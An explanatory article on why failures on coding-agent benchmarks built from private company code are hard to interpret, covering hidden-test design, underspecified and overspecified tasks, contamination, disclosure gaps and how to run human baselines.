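# Coding benchmarks on private code: human baselines, poorly specified tasks and what a failure rate means

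## What does a failed coding task show?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic grading. Researchers and companies use them to compare AI coding agents, which are language models that can read a body of code, change it and run commands. Most well-known benchmarks use open-source software, which anyone can read. Some benchmarks use companies' private code, and their makers report that even the best agents fail most of the tasks.

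The record of a failed coding task shows only that at least one test didn't pass, which can happen for quite different reasons. The agents' lack of ability often explains part of a benchmark's failure rate, but not necessarily all of it.

### How a task is made

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, which stores the files and the history of changes to them. Each saved change is a commit. To change the main version of a shared project, a programmer usually opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge one or more commits. Colleagues read and discuss the proposal, then accept or reject it. A careful programmer includes new tests in the pull request as well as new code. A test is a small program that runs part of the project on known inputs and checks the result.

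Past pull requests therefore contain most of what a benchmark needs. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for many later benchmarks with *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved a reported issue (a bug report or feature request) and changed the project's tests. For each one, they restored the code from before the change and ran the new tests before and after applying the rest of the pull request. They dropped cases where no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

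The agent gets the old code and the text of the issue, and has to produce a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. Everything it is told about the task makes up the specification. The original engineers' change, which the agent never sees, serves as the reference solution, also called the gold patch. In SWE-bench, the issue text averages 195 words and the code averages 438,000 lines, so a lot of what an engineer would want to know is either in the code or not provided.

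Two groups of hidden tests grade each patch, which *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) calls evaluation tests and regression tests. Evaluation tests (FAIL_TO_PASS in SWE-bench) fail on the old code and must pass on the new code. Regression tests (PASS_TO_PASS) pass on the old code and must still pass, which guards against a patch that adds the feature but breaks something else. A patch resolves the task only if it passes every test in both groups, so failing one test out of fifty counts the same as failing all of them.

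*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard reason for using tests instead of comparing code with a reference solution, which is that many different programs do the same job and a text comparison can't recognise them. Tests should accept any program that behaves correctly, but how well they do so depends on who wrote them and why. The tests in a pull request are usually written to check one particular change.

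The resolution rate is the share of attempts that pass all the hidden tests, and the failure rate is the remainder. Because a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators often attempt each task several times and report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them pass, Chen and colleagues estimate this chance as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

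where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all failures. Averaging over the tasks gives the benchmark's score. An agent that passes once in four attempts gets 25% at pass@1, 50% at pass@2 and 100% at pass@4, so a score means little until the reader knows k. For k = 1 the formula shrinks to c/n, which makes pass@1 the same thing as the resolution rate whenever every task gets the same number of attempts. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses it this way for the benchmark DeepSWE, counting the share of passing attempts over four runs of the full set.

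A single run gives a rough estimate of an agent's pass rate. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of SWE-bench. They found that pass@1, the share of tasks solved in one attempt, varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they picked.

The score also depends on the harness, the software around the model. A model by itself only produces text, and the harness lets it read files, edit code and run commands. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that GPT-4o resolved 23% of the tasks in one harness and 33.2% in another.

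### One task, five causes

In an invented example, an engineer at a company added late fees to its billing program in a pull request. A benchmark author restores the code from before that change and gives the agent this instruction: "Add a late fee to overdue invoices. The fee is 1.5% of the amount due." The hidden evaluation test creates an overdue invoice for $83.00, calls a function named `apply_late_fee` and expects 125 cents. The regression tests check that the program adds up and prints invoices as before.

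The exact fee is 124.5 cents, which has to be rounded to a whole cent. The engineer rounded it up to 125. Another common rule, banker's rounding, rounds a half to the nearest even number, which gives 124.

Now an agent attempts the task, and the results show a failure.

Perhaps the agent compared two dates the wrong way round and charged the customers who still had time to pay. The instruction was clear, and any reviewer would call this a bug. Real errors of this kind can be very small. *RoadmapBench* (2026), which covers larger upgrades to open-source projects, includes a case where the model Kimi-K2.5 had to write a function for the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality. In the last step, it divided by n − 1 instead of multiplying by n/(n − 1), and nothing about the task excuses that mistake. Six of the seven tests passed, and the seventh failed because the function returned 0.125 instead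 of 0.5.

Alternatively, the agent may have handled the dates and arithmetic correctly but used banker's rounding, when the finance department has always rounded half-cents up. Everyone involved in the original pull request knew this, but nobody put it in the instruction, and it can't be found in any file in the repository. The task is underspecified because the grade depends on a requirement that is neither stated nor reasonably discoverable. If the program already had a discount function that rounded half-cents up, a competent engineer would look there and copy the rule, so the failure would be the agent's.

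Suppose instead that the agent's code calculates the fee correctly, but the agent named its function `add_late_fee`. The test stops before checking any amount because it can't find a function called `apply_late_fee`. The test is overspecified, because it requires a detail that the specification leaves open, and the result is a false rejection, a correct solution graded as a failure. Aggarwal and Hu give a real example from Django, a framework for building websites. The issue reports that a date-entry form crashes on a very large year, and the evaluation test requires the repaired code to return exactly the string "0-0-0". A patch that returns what the user typed, as the form already does for other invalid dates, fixes the crash but fails the test.

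Numbers can cause the same trouble as names. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes a benchmark whose grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and other faults and moved to a less restrictive harness, the score of the model Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 95%. Because several things changed at once, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from fixing the rounding problem.

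With both the rounding rule and the function name, the test checks something the agent didn't know. The company needs half-cents to round up, so the fix is to state that rule in the task. The function name doesn't matter to the company, so the test can be loosened to accept other names, or the agent can be given the name. Real tasks can have both faults. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, which reports that one setting of a function has no effect. The hidden test requires a warning that the setting is going away, but the issue doesn't mention that decision. The test also requires the warning's exact wording, which the developers settled in a discussion the agent couldn't read.

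Outdated instructions in the repository can also mislead the agent. Suppose the billing program used to store money as decimal dollars and now stores it as whole cents, but the repository's instruction file for coding agents still describes the old format. An agent that trusts the file returns 1.25 where the rest of the program expects 125. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects with this sort of conflict and found that 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file. But Claude Code, one of the two agents they tested, followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about how to store money. It is harder to decide whether to count such a failure against the agent than in the other cases, because the agent could have read the current code.

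Sometimes the patch is correct but the test or its environment fails. The test might download a list of bank holidays from a web address that no longer works, or the container (the sealed-off environment in which the code runs) might run out of memory. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, needed repairs to 28 of its 89 tasks. In nine of them, something on the internet had changed since the benchmark's release, and eight didn't allow enough computing resources for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that as many as 6% of tasks in the company's own runs of the same benchmark were failing on infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. But simply adding that 6% back to the score would be a mistake. When Anthropic raised the memory limits moderately, crashes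 fell but the success rate hardly changed, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway.

### Telling the causes apart

All five events produce the same score of zero, as does an attempt that never began. *Mingbird* (2026) compared harnesses for small models and found that one harness used no tools in 21 of its 72 runs. The score alone cannot distinguish those runs from real attempts that produced wrong answers.

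Changing one thing and rerunning the test helps show why a task failed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the grader and the environment before blaming the agent, by checking whether the patch still fails when something around it changes. In the late fee example, if the reference solution also fails in the same container, the environment is suspect. If the agent's patch passes once its function is renamed to `apply_late_fee`, the name was the only problem. If it still fails, the rounding may be wrong as well, since one attempt can fail for two reasons.

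Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is most often broken. A reference solution doesn't rule this out, because it proves only that a passing patch exists. A human baseline, in which people attempt the same tasks under the same conditions, can test whether a person could write such a patch from the instruction alone.

The remaining cases take judgement, but experts seem to agree fairly well when they can see the agent's full record of actions and the test results. For *RoadmapBench*, two annotators with this information independently sorted 40 attempts into faults of the task and faults of the model. Their agreement was 0.83 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

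### When a wrong solution passes

Grading also errs in the agent's favour. The late-fee test uses only one invoice, which is unpaid and overdue. Suppose the agent's code adds a late fee to every invoice whose due date has passed, including those that customers have already paid. No test includes a paid invoice with a past due date, so the code passes. This is a false acceptance, and in a real company the wrongly charged customers would complain.

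*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case in Django. The task was to pass a database password to another program that accepts only text, so the code had to convert any password stored as a number. The original test used only a text password, and 25 patches without the conversion passed. Across SWE-bench Verified, stricter tests rejected 19.78% of leading agents' patches that had passed the original tests. A language model generated the stricter tests, so some of the rejected patches may be correct, although Yu and colleagues loosened tests that were tied too closely to the reference solution.

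If an agent has a 70% failure rate, its work may be wrong on more or less than 70% of tasks. Rejecting correct work raises the failure rate, and accepting incorrect work lowers it. These errors could cancel out, leaving the overall rate about right even though some individual tasks are graded incorrectly.

### What depends on the cause

If a company's agent fails the late-fee task by charging the wrong customers, the company should keep it away from billing, or at least check its work closely. If the agent failed because the instruction left out the rounding rule, the company should rewrite the instruction, since a better model won't help much. *RoadmapBench* repaired its faulty tasks, and the share of the benchmark that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved rose from 19.1% to 30.4%, while Kimi-K2.5's rose only from 6.1% to 7.1%. Some of the gain may be luck, since only the repaired tasks were rerun,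 but the faulty tasks seem to have understated mainly the stronger model's ability.

Developers also use these scores to judge how dangerous a model is. In 2024 OpenAI counted SWE-bench among the tests for the "Medium" level of model autonomy in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling risky capabilities. It rebuilt the benchmark partly because faulty tasks made models look less capable than they were. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, written after an audit of a later benchmark, OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the arguments that a system is safe enough to release. For these decisions, the direction of the error matters more than its size. Tests that accept wrong solutions can trigger precautions too early, which wastes time and money. If the tests reject correct solutions, a model can cross a risk threshold while its score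 is still below it, and the precautions come too late.

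## Why is a benchmark on private code hard for outsiders to check?

Rerunning the reference solution or renaming a function can help show why a task failed, but this requires access to the code, the tests and the agent's patch. The makers of private-codebase benchmarks mostly keep these from the public. They have a good reason, since AI developers train their models on much of what is public.

### Why benchmarks use private code

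If a benchmark author builds a task from an old pull request in an open-source project, the reference solution is already on the internet. A model may have learned it in training, which researchers call contamination. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an example from 2023, when GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

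OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) explains that scores on the benchmark had come to depend increasingly on how much of it a model had seen in training. OpenAI stopped reporting the scores and advised other developers to do the same.

Code that has never been on the internet removes most of this worry. Some risk remains because testing a commercial model usually means sending the test material to its developer's servers. Truong and colleagues point out that the developer could log the material there, and that it could end up in later training data.

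### Real-SWE and its 38.8%

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents a benchmark of ten tasks, each set in a production codebase that the company licensed from a business. The codebases include those of an event-invitation app with more than 200,000 users and a consumer finance platform that has processed over 100,000 bank statements.

Specific Labs tested eight configurations, each a model paired with a harness, and ran each one eight times on every task, for 80 attempts per configuration and 640 in all. Claude Fable 5.1 in the Claude Code harness did best, passing 31 of its 80 attempts (38.8%). GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex CLI came second with 33.8%, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in the same harness came last with 16.2%. Across all eight configurations, about 27% of attempts passed.

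The New Stack, a technology news site, reported in a headline that AI's best coding agent "fails 60% of the time". The figure matches the result, since 49 of 80 attempts (61%) failed. But "of the time" suggests a failure rate for programming work in general, and the attempts covered ten tasks. The blogger claudenews (2026), who linked to the article in *The benchmark that should make everyone pause*, asked what "failed" meant in practice. It could mean a wrong patch, a partial fix, broken tests or too little context.

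The leaderboard has no row for human engineers, so a reader can't tell from it whether people given the same ten instructions would pass nearly every time or fail about as often as the agents.

Real-SWE, which uses private company code, is a different benchmark from the similarly named *RealSWE* (Lee, 2026). *RealSWE* takes tasks with known reference solutions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro and rewrites them to read more like the short, casual requests that programmers type.

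### The invoice-tax task

Specific Labs published the full instruction, about 170 words long, for one Real-SWE task. A billing program has been issuing every invoice without tax, and the agent has to fix it before billing reopens on Monday. The agent gets the program's code, a ledger database, and test and live versions of TaxJar, a service that calculates sales tax.

The left column below lists what the instruction requires, and the right column lists missing details that an agent would probably need.

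| Stated in the instruction | Left for the agent to find |
| --- | --- |
| Each business uses one of three methods: a rate it maintains itself, a rate based on the buyer's address, or no tax | Where the program stores each business's method and rate |
| An exempt customer pays no tax, whatever the method | How the program records an exemption |
| An address-based calculation needs both addresses, the priced lines and the business's product category | The format of the request, and whether prices are before or after discounts |
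| The account a business is on decides whether the request goes to the test or the live tax service | Which setting tells the two kinds of account apart |
| If the tax service refuses an address, the program must report this and still issue the invoice | Where to report it, and what tax to put on the invoice |
| The invoice shows the rate, the tax and the gross amount | The names of the fields, and the rounding rule |
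| Once an invoice is settled, the program files the sale with the tax service under the invoice's number | Which event counts as settlement |
| Invoices between European parties show both VAT numbers | Which countries count as European |

Most of the right column looks like information that engineers ordinarily find for themselves. A working billing program must store its customers and invoices somewhere, and an engineer would expect to find the field names by reading the code.

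Two of the gaps are more worrying. Suppose the tax service refuses an address. One agent issues the invoice with zero tax and writes a line in the program's log. Another does the same but also adds a record to the ledger, where the finance staff will see it. Both have reported the problem without stopping the invoice, but if the hidden test requires a ledger record, the first agent fails. That is fair if the program already records other failures in the ledger, because the agent could have copied the pattern. Otherwise, the test accepts only one reading of an open instruction.

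"European" is similar. Britain, Norway and Switzerland all charge VAT but aren't in the European Union. If the code has a list of European countries, the agent should use it. Without a list, a test with a British seller and a French buyer would measure whether the agent guessed correctly.

These tests are hypothetical. The real ones may check neither point, or the instruction and the code together may settle both.

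### A rule that readers can't test

Specific Labs has a good rule for such cases, that any behaviour the grader requires must be "stated or reasonably discoverable". A task that meets this rule isn't underspecified in the sense used here, even if its instruction is very short.

The company also describes its prompts as "slightly underspecified", at about the level of DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench, but says they don't leave out instructions. It seems to use the word more loosely, for instructions that leave details to the code. The comparison with Terminal-Bench is only mildly reassuring because many of its tasks needed repairs, though often for reasons other than missing requirements.

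To test the rule, a reviewer has to list everything the hidden tests demand and look for each item in the instruction. Anything missing from the instruction has to be somewhere the agent could look. In Real-SWE that may be outside the code, because the tools in its task environments include Slack, email, Google Drive and the project tracker Linear. For the invoice task, the reviewer would need at least the repository, the ledger and the tests. A reader has only the instruction, so they can spot gaps in it but can't check whether the agent could find the missing information elsewhere.

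Full access to a benchmark let Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, check whether its tests depended on details that the tasks left out. Ding built a program that extracts every name, file path and fixed value that a scored test depends on, then classifies each by whether the task states it or an agent could infer it. Of the 98 graded tasks in the benchmark, SWE-Milestone, 25 had a test that depended on a name or path that was neither stated nor inferable.

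Ding also applied the audit to four other benchmarks, and the share of affected tasks seemed to vary with how the benchmark was made. A third or more of the tasks had the problem where the specification was a set of release notes or a summary by a language model, but almost none did where people had screened the tasks or written them to fit the tests. So outsiders could learn something from a detailed account of who wrote the instructions, what they worked from, and who checked the result against the tests, which could be published without revealing any code.

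### Three levels of access in SWE-Bench Pro

A benchmark can be partly open. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by the data company Scale AI, has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, divided into three sets with different rules.

| Set | Tasks | Source of the code | What the makers publish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and results |
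| SWE-Bench Pro, held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Neither, for now |
| SWE-Bench Pro, commercial | 276 | 18 startups' private repositories | Results |
| Real-SWE | 10 | Code licensed from companies | Results and the wording of a sample task |

The open-source projects in the first two sets all have copyleft licences, which let anyone use the code but require people who distribute modified versions to release them on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this condition to deter AI developers from training on the code, but it doesn't seem to have worked completely. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it attached a note to the model's score on the public set saying that labs had seen evidence of memorization.

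The held-out set helps show whether a model has memorized some of the public set or its developers have tuned it to those projects. Its tasks resemble the public ones but come from other projects, so if a model does much better on the public set, one of these has probably happened. The commercial set can't give such a clean comparison, because it contains a different kind of code, as well as being secret.

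Deng and colleagues built all three sets in much the same way. They looked for pairs of consecutive commits that together showed an issue being resolved. They separated the changes to test files from the other changes, which became the reference solution, and dropped trivial edits. Commit messages often have too little detail to work from, so people wrote a fuller problem statement and a list of requirements for each task. If the tests call new functions or classes by name, the agent also gets those names. Engineers built an environment for each project and ran the tests on the reference solution several times to remove unreliable tests. Reviewers then removed tests that were too broad or irrelevant to the task.

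On the public set, GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of tasks with the added requirements and names, but only 8.4% with the problem statement alone. About two-thirds of its successes therefore depended on the quality of the added text. Anyone can read and judge that text for the public set, but readers have to trust that it is good for the commercial set.

Outsiders can't read the tests for the commercial tasks either. Because OpenAI could read the public tasks, it was able to estimate in July 2026 that about 30% of them were broken. The commercial tasks may have similar faults, but outsiders can't count them.

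Even the published scores can be hard to interpret. In the 2025 paper, GPT-5 resolved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the commercial ones, a gap of 26 points. Deng and colleagues took the low commercial scores as a sign of how difficult company code is. But with a spending limit of $2 per task, GPT-5's public score was 25.9%, which would shrink the gap to 10 points. Deng and colleagues don't state a spending limit for the commercial results, so it isn't clear which public score they should be compared with. Some of the remaining gap may be due to worse specifications or stricter tests in the commercial tasks.

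Those scores are also out of date. Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, checked Scale AI's leaderboards in September 2026 and found Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at the top of both, with 61.5% on the public set and 51.5% on the commercial set. The best commercial score a year earlier was 17.8%. Changes of harness may account for part of the rise, but memorized solutions are a much less likely explanation than they would be on public code. This is the best argument for keeping the code secret, because it lets a private benchmark show progress that a public one can't, even if nobody outside knows exactly what its failures mean.

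### What the makers sell

The companies that make these benchmarks mostly have something to sell to AI developers or to the people who use their models.

Scale AI supplies training data as well as evaluations. Truong and colleagues warn that the data it gives clients could resemble its test tasks, which would give those clients an advantage. Turing's *SDLC Benchmark & RL* offers a benchmark on private enterprise code alongside reinforcement-learning environments, which are automatically graded practice tasks for training models. A low score on the benchmark is a reason to buy the practice tasks. (Turing says it validates agents' outputs against human solutions, which is some evidence that people can do the work but isn't necessarily a human baseline.) Specific Labs holds licences to code that AI developers can't find on the internet, and headlines about how badly their models handle it can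 only make that code look more valuable.

Other makers would gain from high scores. Ramp, the finance company behind Ramp SWE-Bench, offers its coding agent, Inspect, to outside customers, so it would presumably like such agents to look capable. AI developers also quote their own private benchmarks. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's GPT-5.5 announcement, in which the company reported a score of 73.1% on an internal test called Expert-SWE, up from 68.5% for the previous model. OpenAI didn't describe the tasks or give results for other companies' models.

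None of this is evidence that anyone has rigged a benchmark, but a benchmark's maker makes many choices that affect the score, and an honest maker can make them badly. One choice is which tasks to keep. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) selected the final 100 tasks for their difficulty for current frontier models. That makes sense, since a test that everyone passes is of little use, but it also means that low scores are partly a result of the selection. Broken tasks are difficult for every model, so choosing tasks that models fail tends to collect broken ones unless somebody checks for them. Readers know about the selection because Pigott disclosed it.

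### What could stand in for the code

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content covers the questions, answers and scoring, and the design covers what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it measures it.

Truong and colleagues base their case for private content partly on economic models of how people respond to being judged. In one, by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, a person knows that one of two scoring schemes will apply but not which, and so spreads effort over everything that might count instead of working on the few things that are rewarded. A developer who can't see the test has a similar reason to improve an AI model in general. The economic result depends on assumptions, such as the person being averse to risk, but Truong and colleagues find that in most such models some secrecy is better when the worry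 is gaming.

Examples from outside coding suggest that a test can be kept secret and still be trusted. The College Board keeps its current SAT questions secret but publishes detailed test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. The US standards agency NIST tests face-recognition software on images that the vendors never see, and publishes its methods and error rates. Unlike most makers of coding benchmarks, NIST also has no product of its own being tested.

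The simplest substitute for full access is a sample of complete tasks. Pigott released 24 of the 100 ExpertCrowd-SWE tasks with their environments, graders and results, and held back the other 76 to limit contamination. A sample of that size can reveal a lot if the maker draws it at random. If ten of the 100 tasks were faulty, a random 24 would miss all ten only about one time in 18. A hand-picked sample gives no such assurance, because the maker will naturally show the best tasks.

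Releasing a sample of tasks works less well when a benchmark has only ten. If Specific Labs released three in full, almost a third of Real-SWE could end up in the next models' training data, and the businesses that own the code would have to agree first. Publishing only the instruction, as with the invoice task, avoids most of that risk, but outsiders then can't check the "discoverable" half of the rule.

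A table of pass counts for each task would help outsiders interpret the total without revealing any private code. Claude Fable 5.1's 31 passes could mean that it solved three tasks every time, a fourth task seven times out of eight, and the other six never, or that it solved every task about three times in eight. In the first case, the six unsolved tasks would be the first to check for faults. In the second, every task would have at least one passing patch from an agent, so impossible requirements would be unlikely and the agent would look unreliable. Specific Labs provides some detail at the task level by analysing sample tasks one by one.

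A benchmark's maker could go further by letting a few outside engineers read the instructions, code, tests and failed patches under a confidentiality agreement and publish how many tasks broke the rule. These auditors could also run a tool like Ding's on the maker's computers and release only the totals. The agreements with the code's owners would have to allow this, and readers would want to know who paid the auditors and who chose the tasks they saw. An outside audit is probably the best option for a benchmark as small as Real-SWE, because it checks the tasks themselves and leaves all of them usable.

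Ganhotra, in an article accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail with each score. The trail would record how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what steps were taken against leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would include a second score for that part. Ganhotra would hold companies' internal benchmarks to the same standard.

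Few benchmarks, even public ones, come close to disclosing everything outsiders need to check their results. OpenAI published its estimate of how many SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, but Ganhotra notes that it didn't publish the labels for individual tasks, so other researchers can't drop the broken ones and recalculate. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Ghaderi (2026) scored well-known papers on how fully they identified the benchmark version, the harness, the model settings, the cost and the kinds of failure. The eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38 out of 1, and the four on older, fixed-question benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models. Ghaderi scored the papers alone and only once, so the averages are rough.

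Fear of contamination can't explain most of these omissions, because a model can't learn solutions from the price of a run or the version number of a harness. Makers of private benchmarks could publish these details now. A list of unstated test requirements would give away part of the answers, but they could publish only the number of such requirements for each task. Readers would still have to trust those numbers unless an outside auditor had checked them against the tasks.

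## What does a human baseline show that a reference solution does not?

To show that a task is fair, makers of coding benchmarks usually cite a reference solution that passes the hidden tests. In the rules for ExpertCrowd-SWE, Vrdoljak, Pigott and colleagues write that "the author's own reference solution proves the task can be done". It proves that the author can do it, but the author also wrote the instruction and the grader, while an agent gets only the instruction and the code.

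People who call a task solvable may be making any of three claims:

- Some patch passes the hidden tests.
- Somebody who has only the specification and what the agent can look up can write such a patch.
- A competent engineer would write one within a given time, such as four hours.

A reference solution proves only that a passing patch exists. In the late-fee example, the engineer's patch passes because the engineer knew the finance department's rounding rule. A newcomer working in Python might well use the built-in rounding function, which turns 124.5 into 124, and fail. Watching a few newcomers attempt the task would probably reveal this problem, which rerunning the engineer's patch would never do.

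### Five runs with the same four mismatches

*SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which AI agents turn material such as Stack Overflow questions into command-line tasks for training other agents. The same agent writes a task's tests and its reference solution. The system then checks that no test passes before work starts and that all of them pass after the reference solution has run.

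One task that passed both checks is to write a script that compresses each project in a folder into a zip archive and produces a JSON report. The instruction describes the report's contents without naming the fields, but the tests require exact field names and values.

| Part of the report | What the tests require | What the five runs wrote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count of archived projects | `archived_successfully` | `successfully_archived` |
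| Count of oversized projects | `skipped_oversized` | `skipped` |
| Status of an archive | `ok` | `success` or `archived` |
| Name of an archive | `cli-tool.zip` | `cli-tool` |

GPT-5.4 attempted the task five times. Every run failed the same two tests with the same errors, and most runs passed all the others. The instruction uses the phrase "successfully archived" for projects, and the runs followed that wording more closely than the tests did for that field. The reference solution passed because its author also wrote the tests and used the same four conventions in both.

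Shen and colleagues asked the agent that wrote the tasks to check its own instructions for ambiguity, but this consistently failed because the agent treated its conventions as obvious. Human authors probably have the same trouble, which is a good reason to exclude them from the baseline for tasks they wrote.

Shen and colleagues instead gave the job to a separate judge, a model with no memory of how the task was created. The judge examines only tasks that every run has failed. It reads the instruction, the test code, the agents' terminal logs and a count of how often each test failed, then decides whether the task is too hard or has a design flaw. It found design flaws in 94 tasks, about 2%, and the system discarded them. The percentage seems to be of all 4,567 tasks in the collection, so the share among tasks that every run failed would be higher.

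A judge that reviews only the tasks all five runs failed will miss some flawed ones. Suppose an instruction leaves out a rule that has two plausible versions, and each run picks the right one half the time. All five runs would fail only once in 32 cases, so the flawed task would nearly always stay in the collection and look moderately difficult. The judge could also flag a sound task as flawed, because five runs of one model share the same tendencies and might all miss something that most engineers would notice.

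### How to run a baseline

The participants in a human baseline should not have helped write the tasks, and they need the same information, tools and grader as the agent.

Participants should get exactly the same text as the agent and the same right to ask questions. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of 60 tasks for coding agents, nobody answers questions during an attempt, and an agent can raise doubts only in its final report. Engineers who could message whoever wrote the task would be doing an easier task than the agent did. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents for businesses, does allow questions, and provides a simulated business user who reveals specifics only when asked.

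METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, has run some of the largest baselines on software tasks. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it used attempts by professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who worked in the same environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. It banned AI tools on most tasks but allowed them on a small set of research tasks, and it warns that this may have raised the human scores.

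Whether to allow AI depends on what the baseline is for. An AI assistant does little harm if the baseline is meant to test whether the specification is sufficient, because the assistant has no access to the finance department's rounding rule either. But it spoils a measurement of how long the work takes a person. Banning AI has become harder, though. METR's *February 2026 progress report* says that in a follow-up trial of how much AI speeds up developers, some developers declined to take part or to include some of their work. METR now considers the method unreliable. A baseline that bans AI could have the same problem, since the engineers who still agree to work without it may not be typical.

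Giving people and agents the same number of hours can also be unfair. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 very large tasks with time limits of two to ten hours for agents, but estimates that a human expert would need 40 to 400 hours. Giving people a generous limit and recording when each person finishes would be more informative, because readers could see how many had passed after one hour, four hours or two days.

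Benchmark makers seldom report such details. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 had a human baseline, but only one of the 49 gave a time limit for the people tested.

Several people should attempt each task, because a single failure is weak evidence that the task is flawed. Suppose competent engineers solve a fair but difficult task half the time. Three engineers will all fail it one time in eight, and five will all fail it one time in 32. With three people per task, a benchmark of 50 such tasks would have about six that nobody solved, even though nothing was wrong with them.

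A single success is much stronger evidence. If one newcomer passes without help, the specification was sufficient for at least that person, unless they guessed. Organisers can check for guessing by asking participants to note where they found each requirement and what they had to assume.

People can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with the task, so the failures need examining too. METR started with about 460 attempts and kept 286 successful ones. It dropped the failures, attempts at tasks outside its chosen set, and attempts with problems such as the use of banned AI tools. In a substantial share of the failures, the person lacked the right expertise or gave up for no clear reason, perhaps from boredom. The pay may have made this worse, because METR offered bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. A participant who was stuck could therefore earn more by guessing or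 giving up and moving to another task.

METR also estimated the task length at which its participants succeeded half the time, which it calls a time horizon. It had paid them for up to eight hours per task, so it expected a time horizon of about eight hours, but the result was about an hour and a half. METR thinks the incentives made this figure artificially low. If it had taken every human failure as a sign of a broken task, it would have thrown out many good tasks.

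The notes on assumptions help to distinguish underspecified tasks from hard ones. If three people fail the same test after making different but reasonable choices about something the instruction left open, the task is probably underspecified. If instead one person compared two dates the wrong way round, another ran out of time and the third broke the invoice printing, the task is probably just hard.

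Wei and colleagues recommended standards for human baselines. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which cites them, is a standard for reporting how AI models do on tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Two of its rules would also suit coding benchmarks. One is that a company should report the human baseline in the same document as its model's score, even if the benchmark's original paper already gives it. The other is to say whether the evaluators decided before or after the test how to interpret scores. A benchmark's maker could announce in advance that it will review any task that five people fail. Otherwise it could see the results and then choose a rule that keeps the tasks it likes.

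### Employees or newcomers?

Private code makes it harder to choose the participants. The company's own engineers know the system, but they also know things that no agent could find out. Newcomers are in roughly the agent's position, but they may fail because they don't know the company's tools.

METR measured how much this can matter in a small comparison on its own code. It took five recent issues from an internal repository and split one into two because it contained two unrelated requests, which made six tasks. It recorded how long the repository's maintainers (the people responsible for the code) took to resolve them, and had outside contractors try the same work. Four of the six tasks have times for both groups.

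| Task | Maintainer's time | Contractor's time | Contractor's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Issue 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1.0 |
| Issue 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| Issue 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (on a slightly different version) | 1.0 |
| Issue 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The maintainers scored the work by hand, as if reviewing a pull request. A score of 1 meant they could merge it unchanged, 0.75 that they had only quibbles, and 0.25 that it needed minor changes before merging. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers, and one of the four still didn't produce work that could be merged.

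Issue 11 only required simple comments in ten Python files. AI models attempted it about 30 times and never completed it. That is surprising for a five-minute job, but less surprising for one that took a contractor an hour and a half. Across the issues, the contractors' times predicted the models' success rates better than the maintainers' times did. METR suggests that its measure of AI ability corresponds better to the work of someone who knows little about the codebase.

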